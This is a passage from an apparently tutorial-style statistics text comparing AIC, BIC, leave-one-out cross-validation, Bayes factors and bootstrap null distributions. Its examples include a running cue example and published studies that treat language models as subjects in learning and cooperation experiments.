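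The results disagree because the model that predicts better is not necessarily the more probable explanation. With 200 answers, fitting two rates improves predictions on average if the true rates differ by more than about seven percentage points. If the difference is smaller, estimating a second rate adds more error than it removes. The observed rates differ by 14 points, so using both makes sense for prediction. BIC compares how probable the answers are under one rate and under two unknown rates, and a 14-point gap is only borderline evidence for that comparison.

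AIC and BIC also differ in their error rates. If the cue had no effect, AIC would still select the cue model in about 16% of samples, regardless of the number of prompts. BIC would select it in about 2% of samples with 200 prompts and 0.2% with 10,000, but it misses small real effects more often than AIC does.

BIC's preference for the baseline is also slight. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, turn BIC scores into approximate probabilities by raising e to the power of −BIC/2 for each model and dividing by the sum over all models. This assumes that the models were equally probable beforehand. Here, it gives the baseline a probability of 0.66 and the cue model 0.34. Even 0.66 may be too high, because with a uniform prior on each rate, restoring the terms that BIC drops would shift the comparison by about 1.8 towards the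 cue model, enough to favour it over the baseline.

When the phrase-only model is added to the candidates, it scores best on both criteria. The same formula gives it a probability of 0.73, against 0.18 for the baseline and 0.09 for the cue model. The earlier figure of 0.66 was relative to only one other model, and neither of those two models took the phrase into account.

### Leaving out one answer at a time

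Cross-validation estimates predictive accuracy without a penalty formula. The researcher hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions for the hidden part. In leave-one-out cross-validation, she hides each observation in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the fitted models assign to the hidden observations.

For the cue example, cross-validation gives scores of −138.64 for the baseline and −137.67 for the cue model. These are 1.01 and 2.03 lower than the maximised log-likelihoods, so cross-validation applies nearly the same penalties as AIC. The cue model scores 0.96 higher than the baseline, or 1.93 on the AIC scale.

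Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe a Bayesian version of leave-one-out cross-validation. It estimates the expected log predictive density (elpd), which is the log-probability the fitted model gives to a new observation, averaged over the true data-generating process and summed over all data points. The model's prediction is an average over parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. To estimate the elpd, leave-one-out removes each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and sums the log-probabilities the fitted models give to the removed observations.

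Refitting a model with each observation left out in turn can be slow. For radon measurements from 919 houses, the refits took Vehtari and colleagues more than 20 hours. Their shortcut fits the model once and reweights the plausible parameter values to approximate removing each observation, which took less than five seconds. It also flags observations so influential that the reweighting is unreliable, and the researcher can refit the model for those.

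Because the score is a sum over observations, a researcher can estimate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores by multiplying the standard deviation of the per-observation differences by √n. Vehtari and colleagues compared two regressions that predict whether households in Bangladesh would switch to another well because of arsenic in their own. One used the arsenic level and the other its logarithm, so the models had the same number of parameters and were not nested. The model with the logarithm scored better by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4.

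In the cue example, the lead is 0.96 and the standard error is 2.03, which gives little reason to prefer either model. The standard error is also doubtful here. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that it can be unreliable when two models make similar predictions, when the dataset is small, or when the models are misspecified and the data contain outliers. More data do not always help when the predictions are similar.

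Leave-one-out can favor the wrong model when two models are similar, as the cue example shows. Suppose the cue has no effect and the true rate is 0.55 on all prompts. The cue model, with its fitted rates of 0.62 and 0.48, would then predict 200 new answers worse than the baseline by 2.00, although leave-one-out puts it 0.96 ahead. The more a useless parameter improves the fit to the sample by chance, the more it worsens predictions on new data. Consistent with this, Sivula and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the estimated and actual differences in simulations with two similar models.

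Researchers often trust a lead of at least two standard errors. In the cue example, the two rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to produce such a lead, whereas the likelihood-ratio test crosses its 5% threshold at about 14. Leave-one-out is therefore poor at detecting small effects. It is more useful when the models make clearly different predictions, or when they are not nested and the likelihood-ratio test does not apply. Vehtari and colleagues warn against using it to choose among many models, because the winner's score will partly reflect luck.

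### What to hold out

In cross-validation, the choice of which data to hold out can determine the result. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how vocabulary grows with experience in children and in language models. For the children, it uses parents' reports of which words their child says, covering 1,841 children learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese.

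In Frank's model, the log-odds that a child says a word equal the child's ability minus the word's difficulty. Ability grows with the logarithm of age, with slope κ. If κ is 1, a month of listening counts the same at any age, and if κ is higher, later months count for more. The full model gives each child their own starting level and κ. The first reduced version uses the same κ for all children, the second also uses the same starting level, and the third and simplest also fixes κ at 1.

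The full model had the best leave-one-out score in all five data sets. The version with a shared κ trailed it by 761 (standard error 40) to 7,880 (standard error 133). The simplest version trailed it by 24,628 to 154,678, but that version lacks both acceleration and differences between children, so the gap can't be attributed to acceleration alone.

Each hidden observation in this comparison is one child's result for one word, so the model still has that child's results for hundreds of other words, including those from the same report. Frank therefore ran a harder test on 371 Norwegian children, in which the model predicted a child's entire next report from earlier ones. With two earlier reports per child, the shared κ predicted better than separate values, by 32.4 per child (standard error 6.8). With five, the two versions predicted equally well. Separate values of κ help to fill in missing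 words but did not improve predictions of a child's next report.

The evidence still supported acceleration itself. Frank compared the shared-κ model with a version that fixed κ at 1 but kept separate starting levels. The shared-κ model, which allows acceleration, predicted the next report better by 92 per child with two earlier reports and by 248 with five.

These elpd comparisons all concern children, and the claim that language models do not accelerate rests on other evidence. Frank trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on up to 24 million words of child-directed speech. As the training data grew, each word's surprisal (the negative log-probability the network gives it) fell, and Frank fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline. The slopes of these curves, which play the role of κ, clustered around 1, while the estimates of κ for children averaged between 10.6 and 13.3.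 Frank also found much higher slopes when fitting the same type of curve to the children's data, so the gap is not due to different estimators.

Frank also reports that the language models have a constant proportional return, meaning that the same proportional increase in data always removes the same share of the remaining error. Every power law has this property, so the evidence for it is how closely a power law fits the error (R² = 0.998). The contrast between children and these networks is large and seems well supported, but the elpd differences in the thousands are evidence only about which model of the children is best.

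### BIC and learning from rewards

Studies that treat a language model as a player in a psychology experiment have more often used BIC. Early in 2024, Schubert and colleagues used it to test whether Claude 1.3, a language model from Anthropic, learns equally from good and bad surprises. Claude played slot machines in 50 simulated runs of 96 choices each, and BIC was used to compare two models of its learning. The simpler model has a single learning rate. The larger one has separate rates for payouts above and below its current estimate, and it reduces to the simpler model when those rates are equal.

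The larger model had an average probability of 0.93, converted from BIC as above. Its learning rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. The BIC formula uses the maximum likelihood, but the researchers used estimates that a prior had pulled towards plausible values, which give a slightly lower likelihood.

In a second task, the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid. The initial model had four learning rates, one each for good and bad surprises on the chosen and unchosen machines. A version with two, one for confirming and one for disconfirming results, won with an average probability of 0.92. The four-rate model can never fit worse, so the smaller model won because of the complexity penalty.

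Hayes and colleagues built on this result a few months later when they tested for relative values. The weight ω on relative values adds one parameter to the absolute-value learner. Their eight candidate models have between three and six parameters, depending on the number of learning rates and β parameters.

The researchers ran five games with four language models and two prompt styles, 30 times each, for a total of 1,200 runs. They pooled the 30 runs in each of the 40 combinations and fitted one set of parameters to each pool. Each pool contains between 2,160 and 3,150 choices, minus a few invalid responses. If the sample size in BIC is the number of choices, which is debatable when each choice depends on earlier ones, then BIC favors including the relative-value weight only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 4. The threshold under AIC is 1.

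In the one game where models with relative values did not win more often, each machine paid either 0 or 1 point. Whenever the two payouts differed, they were worth 0 and 1 on both the absolute and relative scales. The weight ω could therefore affect predictions only through rounds in which both machines paid the same. This gives the game little power to separate the two models, so the penalty favours the smaller one. BIC's preference for absolute values there is weak evidence that the language models ignored relative ones. They showed a small bias in this game when prompts spelled out the comparison between payouts, choosing the machine with the higher relative value 78.7% of the time, compared with 75% for an ideal player.

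A win by BIC is also weak evidence of an effect's size. In the largest model, the average ω was 0.13 with neutral prompts and 0.26 with prompts that spelled out the comparisons. The language models' choices therefore fit a learner that relies mostly on absolute values and less on relative ones.

### When a model wins for 53% of agents

Hayes and colleagues counted how often each model ranked first across their 40 combinations. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) made the same count across individual players. It compared 764 people with 800 agents, all copies of the language model Llama-3.3-70B prompted to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

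Each player chose a location from 1 to 9. Higher locations offered larger rewards but carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The players completed 120 rounds alone and then 60 in pairs. Each pair's outcome depended on the midpoint of its two choices. Both people and agents moved towards their partners on average.

Three models differ in whether and how a player takes the partner into account. The first leaves out the partner and has three parameters, for attitude to risk, speed of learning and how far a lesson about one location carries over to others. The second adds a shift in the player's attitude to risk. The third, the other-regarding model, instead adds a weight w on the location where the player expects the partner to go. The first model is nested in both others.

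| Model | Free parameters | People: mean BIC | People: share won | Agents: mean BIC | Agents: share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the partner | 3 | 674.0 | 11.1% | 450.5 | 18.4% |
| Shifted attitude to risk | 4 | 656.3 | 20.9% | 435.4 | 28.9% |
| Other-regarding | 4 | 630.1 | 67.9% | 416.8 | 52.8% |

The other-regarding model wins in both groups, but another model has a lower BIC for 47% of the agents. This share alone can't establish that those agents use a different procedure, because it counts a BIC difference of 0.1 the same as a difference of 50. A difference of 0.1 gives the two models approximate probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Reporting each agent's probabilities, or the distribution of the differences, would separate the clear cases from the unclear ones.

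The penalty also affects the shares. With 180 choices per player, adding the weight w has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.6 before the other-regarding model beats the one that ignores the partner. An agent that gives its partner a small weight could easily miss this threshold and be classified as ignoring the partner. The penalty doesn't affect the choice between the two larger models, since they have the same number of parameters.

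The fitted weights are more informative than the shares. They average 0.34 in people and 0.21 in agents, and 42% of agents have a weight of zero or less. For 17% of agents the weight is exactly zero, so the other-regarding model makes the same predictions as the model that ignores the partner, and BIC must select the latter. Another 25% have a negative weight, so they move away from the partner's expected choice. If the other-regarding model wins for such an agent, that is evidence that the partner affects its choices, but the effect is the opposite of compromise.

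BIC's penalty may also be wrong for many agents, because BIC relies on the Laplace approximation, which assumes that the likelihood peaks inside the allowed parameter range. The estimate for attitude to risk is at its upper limit in 29% of agents, compared with 5% of people, and the estimate for learning rate is at its upper limit in 32% of agents.

The 53% also doesn't estimate how common the procedure is among language models, because all 800 agents ran on the same network and the researchers decided how many pairs of each type to include. A different mix of pairs would probably have changed the share, since the average weight was 0.39 when an averse agent played with a neutral one and 0.00 when a risk-taking agent played with a neutral one.

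The other-regarding model's share for people fell from 90% to 68% when Okada and colleagues recomputed every model's likelihood in the same way. The stored results from the original human study had used two different conventions to compute the likelihoods of the competing models. Information criteria are comparable only if every model's likelihood covers the same observations and follows the same conventions.

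The lower BIC for agents shows that their choices were easier to predict than people's. Without the BIC penalty, the other-regarding model gives choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.33 for agents and 0.18 for people. Guessing among nine locations would give 0.11. The lower BIC does not mean that the model suits agents better than it suits people, since the two groups made different choices.

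People and agents can behave differently even when the same model has the best BIC score for both. Using a separate regression on the changes from round to round, Okada and colleagues found that people adjusted their choices in response to their partner's last move, while the agents showed no detectable response of this kind. None of the three candidate models includes a response to the partner's last move as such, so their BIC scores could not have revealed this difference.

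## Bayes factors

BIC approximates a model's marginal likelihood but leaves out the prior on its parameters. A Bayes factor keeps the prior. It is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods:

Bayes factor = P(answers | mechanism model) / P(answers | baseline)

Each of these probabilities is the likelihood averaged over the parameters θ, weighted by the prior π:

P(answers | model) = ∫ P(answers | θ) π(θ) dθ

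A Bayes factor of 5 means that the answers are five times as probable under the mechanism model as under the baseline. A Bayes factor of 0.2 means that they are five times as probable under the baseline. A Bayes factor can therefore be evidence for the baseline, whereas a high p-value is only a lack of evidence against it. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) traces the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys.

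### How averaging penalises flexibility

The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the two models at their best parameter values. A Bayes factor compares them over all the values their priors allow.

In the cue example, the baseline's average likelihood under a uniform prior is about 0.09 of its peak. The mechanism model has two rates, also with uniform priors, and its likelihood is high only when both are near the right values, so its average is only 0.015 of its peak. Its peak is 7.3 times as high as the baseline's, but its average is only about 1.25 times as high. Averaging therefore penalizes the extra parameter without anyone having to choose the size of the penalty.

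The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model predicts the answers one after another. With a uniform prior on a rate, the probability that the next answer is A is (A's so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2). That is 1/2 for the first answer and 2/3 after a single A. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed answers gives the marginal likelihood. The mechanism model estimates each of its two rates from half the answers, so it makes poor early predictions twice, once for each rate. Leave-one-out cross-validation barely penalizes the model for having two rates, since it predicts each answer from all the others.

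A model can therefore fit better and still have a lower marginal likelihood. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) gives an example from CORE, a neural network that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers compared two ways of encoding the text, one based on speech sounds and one on the word fragments that language models normally use. The word-fragment version fitted the training data better, but the speech-sound version had a log marginal likelihood 110,303 higher and predicted held-out sessions better.

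### The cue example in closed form

For a rate with a uniform prior, the average likelihood of a particular sequence of n answers containing a A's is a! (n − a)! / (n + 1)!. This gives:

baseline: 110! × 90! / 201! = 1.489 × 10⁻⁶¹

mechanism model: (62! × 38! / 101!) × (48! × 52! / 101!) = 1.855 × 10⁻⁶¹

The Bayes factor is 1.25 in favour of the mechanism model. The BIC approximation, converted from the earlier scores, gives 0.52, which favours the baseline. Both are so close to 1 that the answers barely distinguish the models.

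The same formula gives the phrase-only model a Bayes factor of 9.8 over the baseline and 7.9 over the cue model. Like BIC, these Bayes factors do not account for how many other features the researcher tried before she found the phrase.

### Odds and grades of evidence

Bayes' theorem turns a Bayes factor into a statement about which model is more probable:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

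Suppose the researcher thought the mechanism model was a quarter as probable as the baseline before she saw the answers. A Bayes factor of 1.25 raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.31, which is a probability of 24%. A colleague who started with even odds would end at 56%. They can agree on the Bayes factor despite disagreeing about the models, provided they accept the same priors on the parameters.

Kass and Raftery suggest the following grades, adapted from those of Jeffreys:

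| Bayes factor | Evidence for the favoured model |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 150 | Very strong |

These grades are conventions. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists this scale beside another on which evidence is "strong" at 10 and "extreme" above 100. A Bayes factor of 15 is therefore positive on this scale but strong on the other. Kass and Raftery also cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should be enough to convict someone only if the odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1.

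Treating a grade as a test result can mislead. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) used Bayes factors to compare groups of LSTMs, an older type of language model, on grammatical agreement, rather than to compare a mechanism model with a baseline. Increasing the training text from 20 to 40 million words gave a Bayes factor of 12.9 in favour of a difference in accuracy, and going from 40 to 80 million gave 0.2. They read any value below 1 as showing no difference. That is reasonable for 0.2, which is 5 to 1 in favour of equal accuracy, but under the same rule the 0.52 from the cue example would count as showing that the cue has no effect.

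### The prior is part of the claim

The hypothesis that the cue changes the rate of A leaves open the direction and size of the change. Under the uniform priors, the cue is as likely to lower the rate as to raise it, and the two rates differ by 33 percentage points on average. If the suspected mechanism is that the language model follows the cue, the prior should exclude pairs of rates in which the cue lowers the rate of A.

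This restriction nearly doubles the Bayes factor. It removes half of the prior, but only about 2% of the posterior probability lies in the removed half, so the factor becomes 1.25 × 0.976 / 0.5, or about 2.4. The same calculation works for any range of effects, if all pairs of rates within the range are equally plausible beforehand:

| Mechanism model for the cue | Bayes factor over the baseline |
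|---|---|
| The cue changes the rate of A in either direction | 1.25 |
| The cue raises it | 2.4 |
| The cue raises it by 5 to 25 points | 6.2 |
| The cue raises it by exactly 14 points | 8.4 |
| The cue raises it by 30 to 50 points | 0.08 |
| The cue lowers it | 0.06 |

If a mechanism predicts the size of its effect, the same 200 answers can thus give much stronger support for it, or strong evidence against it. The researcher has to derive the prediction from something other than these answers. If she chooses the range of 5 to 25 points after seeing a difference of 14, she uses the data twice to get the figure of 6.2.

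Earlier experiments are one source of such predictions. Kass and Raftery describe a study of a bacterial strain in which biologists expected two mutation rates to be equal. The prior for the alternative hypothesis came from data on 12 other strains, which showed how much the two rates usually differ. The Bayes factor was 0.065, or 15 to 1 in favour of equal rates. A researcher who has measured the effect of cues in a dozen other language models could set her prior in the same way.

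Where no such data exist, she can report the result for several effect sizes. Kass and Raftery do this to test the belief that the basketball player Vinnie Johnson had good and bad days. With data from 380 games, the Bayes factor for variation between games was 0.16 if his underlying success rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and 0.017 if the standard deviation was 4.9 points. The data are strong evidence against large swings in form but do not rule out small ones.

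The Bayes factor also depends on the baseline's prior. It can compare the baseline with the noisy rule from the beginning of the cue example, which the likelihood-ratio test could not do because the two are not nested. With a uniform prior on ε, the noisy rule has a Bayes factor of 5.1 over the baseline. A coin flip, which has no parameters to average over, has a Bayes factor of 4.2 over the same baseline, so the noisy rule's Bayes factor over the coin flip is only 1.2. Most of the noisy rule's apparent support comes from the baseline's prior, which gives as much weight to a language model that answers A 5% of the time as to one that answers A half the time.

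### Lindley's paradox

A p-value and a Bayes factor can point in opposite directions, and the conflict grows with the sample. Suppose the researcher collects more prompts, half of them with the cue, and the likelihood-ratio statistic stays at 3.97. Since a larger sample makes the rates more precise, the observed difference between them must be smaller:

| Prompts | Observed difference | p-value | Bayes factor, BIC approximation | Bayes factor, uniform priors |
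|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 points | 0.046 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 points | 0.046 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 points | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

With 2,000 prompts, the test still rejects the baseline at the 5% level, while the BIC approximation favours the baseline by about 6 to 1. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. The p-value is calculated under the baseline alone, where a difference of 4.4 points or more would be unusual. The Bayes factor also depends on how improbable such a small difference is under the mechanism model, whose uniform priors put most of their weight on much larger differences.

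Spitzner gives a formula for a simpler case that shows what drives the paradox. The observations are normal with a variance of 1, the baseline fixes their mean at zero, and the alternative gives the mean a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If Z is the usual test statistic, then

Bayes factor for the baseline = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−wZ²/2), where w = nτ²/(1 + nτ²)

When n grows and Z stays fixed, the exponential hardly changes but the square root keeps growing. The sample size and the width of the prior enter only through nτ², so making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as many observations. With Z² = 3.97 and n = 200, the Bayes factor for the alternative is 0.51 if τ is 1, and 0.05 if τ is 10. A researcher who picks a very wide prior to seem neutral therefore makes the Bayes factor favor the baseline. This is known as Bartlett's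 paradox.

For this value of Z, the formula gives a Bayes factor of at most 2.2 in favour of the alternative, whatever the value of τ or the sample size. A p-value just below 0.05 is therefore weak evidence even with the most favourable prior of this kind. A prior that fixes the direction of the effect in advance can at most roughly double this maximum.

Kass and Raftery regard it as an advantage that Bayes factors require stronger evidence for an extra parameter as the sample grows. Under the BIC approximation, a t statistic has to exceed 2.15 with 100 observations, and 3.03 with 10,000, for the Bayes factor to favour the extra parameter at all. They cite a sociological data set with 113,556 cases, where a chi-squared test rejected a meaningful model that explained 99.7% of the deviance (a measure of misfit), but the Bayes factor favoured it. Raftery (1995) reports that BIC became popular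 in sociology because of such problems with p-values.

Even in a large sample, a Bayes factor that favors the baseline can mislead if the mechanism predicts small effects. In the example with 2,000 prompts, uniform priors give a Bayes factor of 0.4, which is evidence against a model in which the cue could have an effect of any size, but little evidence about a weak cue. If the mechanism model allows the cue to raise the rate of A by at most 10 percentage points, the Bayes factor is about 4, which favors the mechanism.

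### Computing the average

The average likelihood has an exact formula in the cue example, but not in most mechanism models. For a learner with several learning rates and a softmax, for example, the researcher must approximate the integral.

The simplest method draws parameter values at random from the prior and averages their likelihoods, but most draws add little to the average. In the cue example, only about 3% of random pairs of rates have a likelihood above a seventh of the peak, and the share shrinks quickly as parameters are added. A few draws with high likelihoods then dominate the average. Another simple method, the harmonic mean, takes draws from the posterior and averages the reciprocals of their likelihoods, so a rare draw with a tiny likelihood can drastically change the estimate.

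The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve, as the derivation of BIC does, but keeps the prior, which BIC drops. As a rough guide, Kass and Raftery suggest distrusting the approximation with fewer than 5 observations per parameter and expecting it to work well in most familiar problems with more than 20.

For nested models, the Savage–Dickey ratio gives the Bayes factor without requiring either marginal likelihood. The researcher fits only the larger model. The Bayes factor for the baseline is the posterior density of the parameter that the baseline fixes, divided by its prior density, with both densities evaluated at the fixed value. In the cue example, the baseline fixes d, the difference between the two rates, at 0. Under uniform priors, the density at d = 0 is 1 before the data and 0.80 after, so the Bayes factor for the mechanism model is 1/0.80, or 1.25.

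The shortcut works only if the baseline's prior on the shared rate equals the larger model's prior on that rate when d is zero. These priors match if the researcher measures the cue's effect as a difference between rates, but not if the researcher measures it in log-odds. The shortcut then gives 0.84, because it compares the larger model with a baseline whose prior favours rates near 0.5. Sampling error also makes the estimated density unreliable when the fixed value lies far out in the tail of the posterior, because few draws fall near it.

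Bridge sampling also works for models that are not nested. It combines draws from the posterior with draws from a simpler distribution q that resembles it, such as a fitted bell curve. For any suitable weighting function h,

marginal likelihood = (average of h × likelihood × prior over draws from q) / (average of h × q over draws from the posterior)

A good h gives most weight to regions that both sets of draws cover, which prevents a few extreme draws from dominating the estimate. Kass and Raftery described an early version, by Meng and Wong, as promising but not yet extensively tested. The method still needs posterior draws from every region with substantial probability. If the sampler misses a second peak, the estimate will be wrong but may still look stable.

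### The same model with two different weights

Variational methods are faster. They fit a simple distribution to the posterior and compute a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The worse the fit, the further the bound falls below the true value. This gap would cancel in the Bayes factor only if it were the same for both models.

*Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026), a preprint from October, shows how far this can fail. It examines Large Language Bayes, a method that has a language model write candidate statistical models as programs, then averages over them with weights based on bounds of this kind. Xu took a standard data set with estimated effects for eight schools and wrote one model in two ways. The first program draws each school's effect from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The second draws a standard normal number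 for each school, multiplies it by τ and adds μ. Because the two programs describe the same model, they have the same marginal likelihood.

The exact log marginal likelihood was −31.31. An approximation that treats the parameters as independent gave a bound of −33.41 for the first program and −31.61 for the second, so the second received 6.1 times the weight. Tightening each bound with 2,000 draws reduced the ratio to 2.2. In a synthetic problem with 64 groups instead of eight, the ratio without this tightening was 31.9.

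Large Language Bayes uses a better approximation, which also captures linear correlations between parameters. It gave the same model weights that differed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 for the eight schools and 3.2 to 8.9 for the 64 groups, depending on the number of draws. These differences are smaller, but they could still decide a close comparison. The larger differences come from a cruder, widely used default, so they show the risk of using that default more than the accuracy of the published method.

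For some other kinds of data, the first way of writing the model gave the tighter bound, so always choosing the second would not correct the problem. The error can also change how models rank. Even with 2,000 draws, the first program's bound was 0.8 too low, and eight of nine simpler rivals scored above it although their exact marginal likelihoods were lower. In the cue example, the same shortfall in the mechanism model alone would reduce the Bayes factor from 1.25 to 0.56.

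Xu suggests writing each model in several ways, checking that the versions are equivalent, and keeping the highest bound. This nearly closed the gap in the eight schools example, but it only helps with versions the researcher thought to include. For mechanism models with two or three parameters, numerical integration on a fine grid is a more direct check because it can give the marginal likelihood almost exactly.

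### Other ratios with similar names

Some quantities that researchers call Bayes factors involve no averaging over parameters. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) define one as "the ratio of the likelihoods" of a sentence under two fixed distributions, a language model's and one that draws every token at random, either uniformly or according to its frequency.

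Calling this ratio a Bayes factor is defensible, because a Bayes factor between two models without free parameters is a likelihood ratio. The language model has many parameters, but training has already fixed them, so the ratio contains no penalty for its flexibility. The ratio measures how much better the model predicts a sentence than a uniform distribution over tokens does, which is different from the evidence for a mechanism. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If it gave each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 1 in 100, the ratio would be about 10²⁷. That would count as very strong evidence on any scale, but only against the hypothesis that the tokens were chosen uniformly at random, and an ungrammatical sentence could easily reach the same ratio. Consistent with this, neither these ratios nor the other scores that Hu and colleagues tried separated grammatical from ungrammatical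 sentences well when the sentences were not paired.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar term, "factor evidence", for its measure of whether a language model's behaviour is Bayesian. The researchers fit many variants of a behavioural model, convert their AIC scores into relative likelihoods, and compare the best Bayesian variant with the best non-Bayesian one among variants that are otherwise alike. This way, neither group is favoured merely for having more variants. But AIC does not depend on the prior. In the cue example, the usual conversion from AIC gives a relative likelihood of 2.7 in favour of the mechanism model, about twice the Bayes factor with uniform priors.

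### Objections and replies

Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the paper on leave-one-out cross-validation with Vehtari, has long criticised Bayes factors. His main technical objection is that they depend on features of the prior that barely affect anything else. Suppose the researcher gives the effect of the cue on A's log-odds a normal prior with mean zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimated effect is 0.53 and the Bayes factor is about 1.7. With a standard deviation of 10, the estimate is 0.57 and the Bayes factor is about 0.2. The estimates are nearly the same, but the Bayes factors favour different models. Gelman generally prefers to estimate the effect within one larger model.

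Navarro (2023) criticizes Bayes factors in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, after using them for years as a psychologist. She argues that the true model is almost never among the candidates. In that case, as she recalls the theory, a Bayes factor tends to select the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is the one whose average log-probability per observation falls least below the true model's. KL divergence depends on every feature of the data, while a researcher may care about only one. A mechanism model could correctly describe the response to a cue and still lose because it

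 poorly describes an unrelated preference for answer A.

Navarro also suspects that modest mistakes in the prior, especially in its tails, can distort the result. When she compared models of memory, the approximation formulas dropped terms as negligible that were still large with about 1,000 observations, and they sometimes rated a nested model as more complex than the full one. She still uses Bayes factors when she understands the models and trusts both the prior and the approximation, but she objects to making them an automatic rule.

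Kass and Raftery point out that the log of a Bayes factor is a difference in predictive scores, so it has a meaning even if both models are false. It then ranks the models by how well they predict the data, without establishing that the better one is correct. The CORE model beat a Transformer of matched configuration by a log Bayes factor of more than a million, yet *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* calls a good fit to human choices "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of human cognition.

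One reply to the complaint that no effect is ever exactly zero is that zero can stand for any effect too small to matter. This approximation works if the range of negligible effects is narrower than about half a standard error. That limit is about 3.5 percentage points in the cue example, which seems reasonable, but it would be about a third of a point with 20,000 prompts. Almost any change to a prompt might shift a language model's answers that much, so in large samples the baseline should allow small effects instead of assuming there is no effect.

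Dependence on the prior is harder to answer, and Kass and Raftery accept that it does not fade as the sample grows. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation over a range of reasonable priors. In one of their examples, 20 people each wrote 50 database queries, and two models predicted their errors, one from the number of conditions in a query and the other from its complexity. The Bayes factor in favour of complexity was about 8 with the Laplace approximation and 10.8 with more accurate integration. The analysts then shifted every prior mean and halved or doubled every prior standard deviation, which produced about ten million combinations. After they removed the unreasonable ones, the lowest Bayes factor was 3.0. They also found that much of the evidence came from a few participants, and concluded that there was some, but not strong, evidence for complexity.

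The cue example does not pass the same test. Halving the standard deviation of the log-odds prior from 1 to 0.5 raises the Bayes factor from 1.7 to 2.2, and widening the prior to a standard deviation of 10 lowers the Bayes factor below 1. A prior that wide is hard to defend because it puts most of its probability on the model almost always following the cue or almost always going against it. But even without that prior, the Bayes factor stays below 3 under every symmetric prior considered here, and it could be higher only if the mechanism predicted a moderate rise in advance.

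## Null distributions from the parametric bootstrap

A likelihood-ratio test needs no prior on the parameters, unlike a Bayes factor, but it does need a null distribution, which is the distribution the statistic would have if the baseline were true. The cue example used the chi-squared distribution, which fails for a common type of mechanism model, in which the language model uses the suspected procedure on only some trials. The parametric bootstrap instead estimates the null distribution by simulating data from the baseline.

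### When the baseline lies at the edge

In another model, the network follows the cue on a share w of the prompts that contain it and otherwise answers by habit. Its best fit matches that of the two-rate model, so the statistic is again 3.97. The baseline is the case where w is 0. Because a share can't be negative, this value is at the edge of the allowed range, whereas the chi-squared formula assumes that the estimate can fall on either side of it.

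If the cue has no effect, the language model will answer A less often with the cue than without it in about half of all samples. In those samples, the best-fitting share is zero, so both models fit equally well and the statistic is zero. In the other half, the statistic follows the usual chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct p-value for any positive statistic is therefore half the one given by the usual formula. A statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.083 by the usual formula and 0.042 by the correct one. For the cue example, the p-value falls from 0.046 to 0.023. Because the usual formula gives p-values that are too large, a test that uses it would miss some real effects.

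The error can also go the other way. Suppose we are testing whether a language model starts applying a rule after it has seen k examples in its prompt. Under the baseline it never applies the rule, so k has no effect on the predictions. Fitting the larger model still involves a search over k, which inflates the statistic in the same way as trying many features of the prompts. If k had ten possible values and their statistics were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold 40% of the time. Statistics for neighbouring values of k are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but there may be no simple formula for it.

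Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Estimating the distance at which narwhal respond to disturbance*, which used the tracks of 11 narwhal to estimate how close a vessel must come before the animals change their behaviour. If vessels never disturb narwhal, this distance has no meaning, but the fitting procedure will still return one. The researchers consider bootstrap tests adequate for ordinary mixture models but computationally intensive, and untested for models like theirs. They instead used a penalty that shrinks spurious thresholds towards zero, and estimated that narwhal react to vessels up to 3.4 kilometres away.

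*On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (Zhang and Volgushev, 2025) describes known results for the statistic in some mixtures. One case tests a single normal distribution against a mixture of two with the same width. If the second component can lie anywhere, the statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, even when the data come from a single normal distribution. This happens because widely separated locations provide an unlimited number of almost independent chances to fit the data well by luck. If the locations must lie within a fixed range, the statistic instead converges to a distribution based on the highest point of a random curve. Zhang and Volgushev's own result covers more flexible alternatives, which allow any number of components. In the normal and Poisson mixtures they studied, a fixed range then prevents this unlimited growth only if the baseline itself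 has finitely many components.

### Simulating the baseline

The parametric bootstrap needs no formula for the null distribution. In the cue example, the researcher would:

1. Fit the baseline to the observed answers, which gives a rate of 0.55.
2. Simulate a new data set from the fitted baseline on the same prompts, here 100 with the cue and 100 without it.
3. Fit both models to the simulated answers and record the likelihood-ratio statistic.
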